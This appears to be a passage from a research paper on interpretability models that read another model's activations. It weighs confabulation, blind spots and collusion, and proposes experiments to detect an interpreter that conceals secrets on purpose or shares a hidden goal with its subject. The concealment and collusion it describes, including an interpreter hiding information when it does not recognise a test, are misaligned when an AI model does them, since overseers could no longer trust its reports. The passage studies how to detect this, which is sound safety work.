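In the table, E marks entries that rest mainly on experiments and A marks entries that rest mainly on argument.

| Choice or test | Confabulation | Blind spots | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the suspect | Supplies concepts, but also lucky guesses (E) | Can still name an inherited secret (E) | No protection (A) |
| Start from an earlier checkpoint | Keeps older false beliefs (A) | Can read secrets learned later (E) | Removes goals learned later (A) |
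| Start from a related model | Keeps shared false beliefs (A) | Avoids omissions specific to the subject (A) | Helps if the relative lacks the goal (A) |
| Start from an independent model | More errors, often easier to notice (E) | May lose rare states in translation (A) | Removes a goal specific to the subject's family (A) |
| Train on activations without the secret | Little effect (A) | Avoids the learned omission (E) | No effect on inherited goals (A) |
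| Train on many planted behaviours | Can cause false reports of those behaviours (E) | Weaker for traits present throughout (E) | May counter a habit of secrecy (A) |
| Train on measured outcomes | Corrects some false self-explanations (E) | Helps only with what researchers measure (A) | Corrects lies only about measured cases (A) |
| Reward accuracy or admitted uncertainty | Fewer false claims, some vagueness (E) | Vagueness can hide omissions (A) | Offers a safe excuse (A) |
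| Withhold or swap activations | Exposes guesses (E) | Shows that a state has no effect on the answer (A) | Looks the same as a blind spot (A) |
| Use facts that one model lacks | Exposes invented answers (E) | Needs a probe to interpret failures (E) | Little information (A) |
| Plant secrets and compare readers | Measures false alarms (E) | Exposes omissions (E) | Weak evidence (A) |
| Probe inside the interpreter | Shows whether information was available (A) | Helps locate an omission (E) | Can't show a motive (A) |
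| Edit a description | Checks the meaning of words (E) | Misses what the text leaves out (A) | Could expose a suspected euphemism (A) |
| Add a second interpreter | Disagreement exposes guesses (A) | Helps if training differs (A) | Helps if it lacks the shared goal (A) |

No experiment has produced an interpreter known to collude, so every entry for collusion is based on argument. Training the interpreter from a different starting point offers the clearest protection, because it could remove the shared goal. The tests mostly detect the effects of a misreport, which look much the same whatever the cause.

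### Why planted secrets say little about deliberate concealment

A blind spot affects planted and real secrets in the same way, so planted secrets are a fair test for it. Bersia and Gaintseva report that, for cooperative Taboo models trained only on secret-keeping data, the ordinary oracle named the secret 94 percent of the time and the same-word oracles named it 35 percent of the time. The ordinary oracle, which doesn't have the blind spot, was therefore about 2.7 times as likely to name the word.

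Deliberate concealment depends on what the interpreter has to gain. Suppose an honest interpreter names a planted secret with probability $s$. A concealing interpreter that is equally able to read the secret names it whenever it recognizes a test or sees no reason to hide that secret. If this happens with probability $t$, a correct answer favours honesty by a ratio of

$$\frac{s}{t\,s} = \frac{1}{t}$$

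For a harmless word like "leaf", which an interpreter has no reason to hide, $t$ could easily be 0.9 or higher. The ratio is then at most about 1.1, so the test can hardly distinguish the two interpreters. Repeating it with other harmless words adds little, because the interpreter has no reason to hide those either. A failure also says little about motive, since a faint signal or a blind spot could cause it too.

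Planting a more serious secret would help only if the interpreter's starting weights contained both the secret and a goal that honest reporting would harm, and if the interpreter didn't recognize the test. An NLA's verbalizer, which reads one activation at a time, may be less likely to recognize a test than an oracle that can reconstruct the whole conversation.

A more direct experiment would give a model such a goal, then start one interpreter from that model and another from the checkpoint saved before the goal was added. Both would train on the same activations from the earlier checkpoint, then interpret states whose disclosure would threaten the goal and equally rare states whose disclosure wouldn't. If only the interpreter that inherited the goal misreported the threatening states, its inherited weights would be the likely cause. Researchers could then change the goal so that disclosure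 served it. The interpreter would probably keep misreporting if it had learned a habit, but should stop if it had been protecting the goal.
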